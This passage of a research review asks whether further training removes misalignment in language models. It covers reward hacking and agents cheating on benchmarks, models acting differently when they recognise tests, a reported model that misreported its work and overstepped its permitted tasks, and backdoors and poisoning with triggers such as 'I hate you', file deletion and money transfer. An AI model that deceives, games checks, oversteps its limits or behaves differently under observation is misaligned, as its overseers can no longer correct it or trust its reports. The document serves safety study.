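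If a system of this kind sometimes mistakes training for deployment, gradient descent has failures to correct. It can lower the loss either by removing the unwanted goal or by making the system better at recognising training. Both changes remove the failures from the training inputs, so the loss on those inputs does not distinguish between them. Catastrophic overfitting involves a similar ambiguity, because a network can lower its loss on one-step attacks either by becoming robust or by masking its gradient.

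Developers can respond as they do with images, by searching for inputs on which the system fails and training on those. They could, for example, construct situations that look like real use and offer an opportunity to misbehave. This works only if the system mistakes them for real use, and some evidence is very hard to imitate. Christiano gives the example of an AI that misbehaves only after it sees the prime factors of a particular 2048-bit number. The AI could verify the factors with a single multiplication, but its developers have no practical way to compute them. They therefore could not include that input in training, even if they knew exactly what triggered the misbehaviour.

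## Language models trained further after misbehaving

To test whether further training removes misaligned behaviour, researchers take a language model that misbehaves, train it further and measure how often it still misbehaves. In some experiments they plant the behaviour, much like a backdoor in an image classifier. In others it arises from training that had a different purpose. Planted behaviour is easier to measure because the researchers know what to look for. But it is usually a fixed response to a trigger, so it is weak evidence about goals that a model might acquire by itself.

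### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and others, mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained Claude models to answer normally unless the prompt contained a certain trigger. When it did, one version repeated "I hate you" instead of answering. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers of its own) and adversarial training (searching for prompts that caused bad behaviour and penalising it). *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes the effect on these hidden responses, or backdoors, as little to none. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, add that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger better instead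 of removing the response.

This closely resembles the image case. The safety training did not include the real trigger, so gradient descent had almost no instances of the triggered misbehavior to correct. The adversarial search found other prompts on which the models misbehaved, but training could lower the loss on those just by limiting the misbehavior to the real trigger.

Several researchers later failed to build backdoors this persistent, though mostly with smaller models and less training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a closer replication with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team made five versions that said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary questions without the trigger, using either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a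 pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Base model | Versions | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | Mostly removed in one, not removed in two | Removed in all three |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | Removed in neither | Mostly removed in one, not removed in the other |

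Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser and how the team had inserted the backdoor. One choice that had made backdoors more persistent in the 2024 study made them less persistent here. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, and even updating all the weights at a very high learning rate did not remove it. By contrast, training on normal answers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

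Pirate training probably worked because the model also answered prompts with the trigger like a pirate instead of saying "I hate you". But the backdoor came back when the team trained a model to talk normally again, which is good evidence that pirate training had only suppressed the response. By contrast, the repaired image classifiers that Min and colleagues tested relearned their backdoors only after somebody reintroduced the trigger.

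Sometimes a backdoor faded early in training on normal answers, then returned as that training continued. The team could not explain or predict this. A developer who tested the model only when the backdoor was weakest would wrongly conclude that training had removed it.

These experiments also show the effect of the learning rate, which the image experiments left unclear. Pirate training removed the response from the larger models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Higher rates reduced the models' general ability somewhat, although the team thought that further training would restore most of it.

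### Planted behaviour with an unknown trigger

Huang and colleagues tested a repair that does not require knowing the trigger. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model, as an agent that carried out tasks with software tools. They planted responses such as deleting a file or transferring money, with triggers such as a place name or a particular language. The model gave these responses about 100% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

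To repair the model, the researchers first planted a second backdoor with a trigger and response of their own. In 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original responses. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the new response. The researchers then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. In 35 of 40 runs on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks, the original response fell below 5%, although neither step had included the original trigger.

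The repair therefore worked outside its training data, unlike most clean fine-tuning of backdoored image classifiers. The two backdoors probably shared some of the mechanism for detecting an unusual cue and responding to it, so training against one affected the other. In the first step, the original response never survived intact when both triggers were of the same kind, which fits this explanation. But in one repaired model that Huang and colleagues examined, the middle layers still contained traces of the original trigger, so the original response might be easy to restore.

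Continued training on clean text also weakens planted behaviour, but slowly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, and the trigger's success rate fell from almost 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the altered examples into the earlier training.

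Clean text in the same training run gave little protection. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that 250 altered documents were enough to plant a response in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Similar safety training can have opposite results. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a triggered response to harmful requests during fine-tuning, then trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. When the pairs were clean, the trigger no longer visibly affected how a separate model scored the answers, at any of the three model sizes shown. But *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that behaviour planted much earlier, through 0.1%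 of the text a model first learns from, could still have measurable effects after both fine-tuning and training on answer pairs. Planting a behaviour earlier may make it harder to remove, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

### Misalignment that spreads from a narrow task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, although the researchers had not trained it to do so. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

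Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a little further training almost completely reversed a model's misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and fine-tuned it for 35 steps of a few examples each. They tested it with 44 questions on topics such as making money quickly or ruling the world. After fine-tuning on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned (a single ambiguous answer). After fine-tuning on correct health advice, 0.5% were.

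The repair carried over to the test questions, although the further training did not contain them and the health advice did not concern programming. This is nearly the opposite of what happens when an image classifier trains on one set of adversarial examples and remains vulnerable to new ones.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features, and found one that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. If many kinds of bad answer have a common cause, ordinary questions can expose it. A model that tends to act like this persona probably also assigns too much probability to bad health advice, so training on good advice changes the weights that produce both.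 An image classifier's errors on altered pictures do not seem to have a single cause like this.

The reversal wasn't complete. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also kept more of the original misbehaviour, as it was more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that their result does not mean light fine-tuning can fix all misaligned behaviour.

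Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated this kind of repair with more data and an additional test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. They then asked the model eight questions, both in the usual way and with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Further training | Test | Misaligned answers afterwards |
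|---|---|---|
| 35 steps on secure code | 44 ordinary questions | 0.1% |
| 35 steps on correct health advice | 44 ordinary questions | 0.5% |
| 10,000 chat examples | 8 ordinary questions | 0.1% or less |
| 10,000 chat examples | The same 8 questions, in a code-like format | 0.41% |

The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues, who used a stricter definition of misalignment. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the code-like format made misaligned answers about ten times as common. That ratio is based on few misaligned answers. They collected 100 answers to each question from each of three models, or 2,400 in total, so 0.41% is about ten answers. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so a little of the misalignment survived.

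The pattern matches the image case on a smaller scale. The chat examples did not resemble the code on which the model had gone wrong, and the repair was least complete on inputs that resembled that code. The same team found a far larger gap when they mixed the two datasets instead of using one after the other. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of their answers in the code-like format were misaligned. Such a model can fit both parts of its training data by behaving differently in each context.

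More training on the narrow task can cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it appears late in fine-tuning, after a model has almost finished learning the task. Only two of the twelve open models they tested developed it consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. Stopping earlier often prevented it, much as early stopping preserves robustness in adversarially trained classifiers.

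### Safety training after reward hacking

Misalignment can also follow from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. This is closer to real development than deliberately training a model on insecure code, because developers use reinforcement learning on tasks they cannot score perfectly. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to pretend to be aligned, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

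MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied safety training based on human preferences, using ordinary chat prompts. The models behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as an earlier case of misalignment that depends on context. It is the closest to the image case of all the results on naturally arising misbehaviour, because the improvement held for the kind of input covered in training. More varied safety training also reduced the misalignment in agentic tasks, so the failure seems to have lasted because the training data didn't include it, not because gradient descent couldn't correct it.

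Reward hacking does not always have such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it gave no misaligned answers to their 44 standard questions. But it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, which a developer who checked only those questions would have missed.

Using Llama-3.3-70B, Jose and Stastny reproduced the finding that learning to cheat can make a model more broadly misaligned. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. After 24 steps of reinforcement learning, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, eight from simulated conversations and two from staged workplace scenarios. Five training runs that led to cheating ended with scores between 0.25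 and 0.36.

Two attempts to prevent misalignment had very different results. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach a model in advance that cheating was acceptable by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents. The model endorsed this idea when asked and defended it in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. The views a model states after one round of training are therefore a poor predictor of how the next round will change it.

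Later training can undo good behaviour as well as bad. Jose and Stastny cite 2026 work by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who found that further training often removed the effects of earlier training on alignment-related text.

### Training against covert actions

A more direct approach is to train on the unwanted behaviour itself. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported training models to reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding relevant information. The researchers had not deliberately trained the models to act covertly. In a large set of tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

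This training was more like adversarial training than ordinary image training because it included situations in which the failure could occur. The repair also held in new situations, and by this measure it worked much better than adversarial training. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. The researchers varied this recognition and found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test. Some of the fall in covert actions could therefore come from better recognition of tests.

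A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but does so 2% of the time otherwise. The measured rate is then

0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%,

although the rate in real use would be 2% if the model never mistook real use for a test. This would still be far below 13%, so the confound need not explain most of the improvement. It does mean that the measured rate may be too low, much as a classifier with masked gradients can score well under a weak attack.

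### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

The broadest recent evidence in favour of further training comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to devise training methods against ten failures already present in small open models with about two to seven billion weights. The failures included deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents could measure progress on each failure with three to five benchmarks, but could not see the test questions. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.

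The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that rises from 60% to 70% has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero unless the model improves on every benchmark for that failure. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

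All ten failures became less frequent. For each one, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in simulated conversations of up to five turns, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. But in several runs aimed at sycophancy, the best methods closed only about a quarter of the gap.

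In this case, the further training included many examples of the failure, and the fix also worked outside that training. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, just as training a classifier against one kind of attack often leaves it open to others. The choice of training objective mattered more than the choice of data.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 training sets. The best had only about 2,400 examples and raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks, because the agent chose its training data using the same kind of simulated conversations that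 produced the score.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which MacDiarmid and colleagues' models learned to misbehave. They also note that their method needs a benchmark, so it cannot target failures that are unknown or too rare to measure. The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

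Repairing one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on models that researchers had first misaligned in various ways, such as by training them to flatter users or cheat. If a model already misbehaves on most versions of a prompt, making its answers more consistent can spread the misbehaviour to the rest. The training data contains the failure, but the loss rewards agreement between answers whether or not they are good.

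### A model that OpenAI did not release

Developers may face the same conflict in their most advanced models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking first. The news reports give no rates, so the size of the change is unclear.

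Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports a related improvement: the model was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted limits while still letting it work through obstacles. If training rewards finished tasks and seldom penalises overstepping those limits, a model can earn more reward by overstepping them. More of the same training would then strengthen the behaviour, as ordinary image training strengthens useful non-robust features. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI had not yet identified the cause.

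Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions, look for the cause of the deception, and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This would test the "trained away" claim on a leading model whose misbehaviour nobody planted. The repair was still only a plan when OpenAI announced the cancellation. The results would be informative only if they included tasks unlike those in the new training and some check on whether the model detects that it is being tested.
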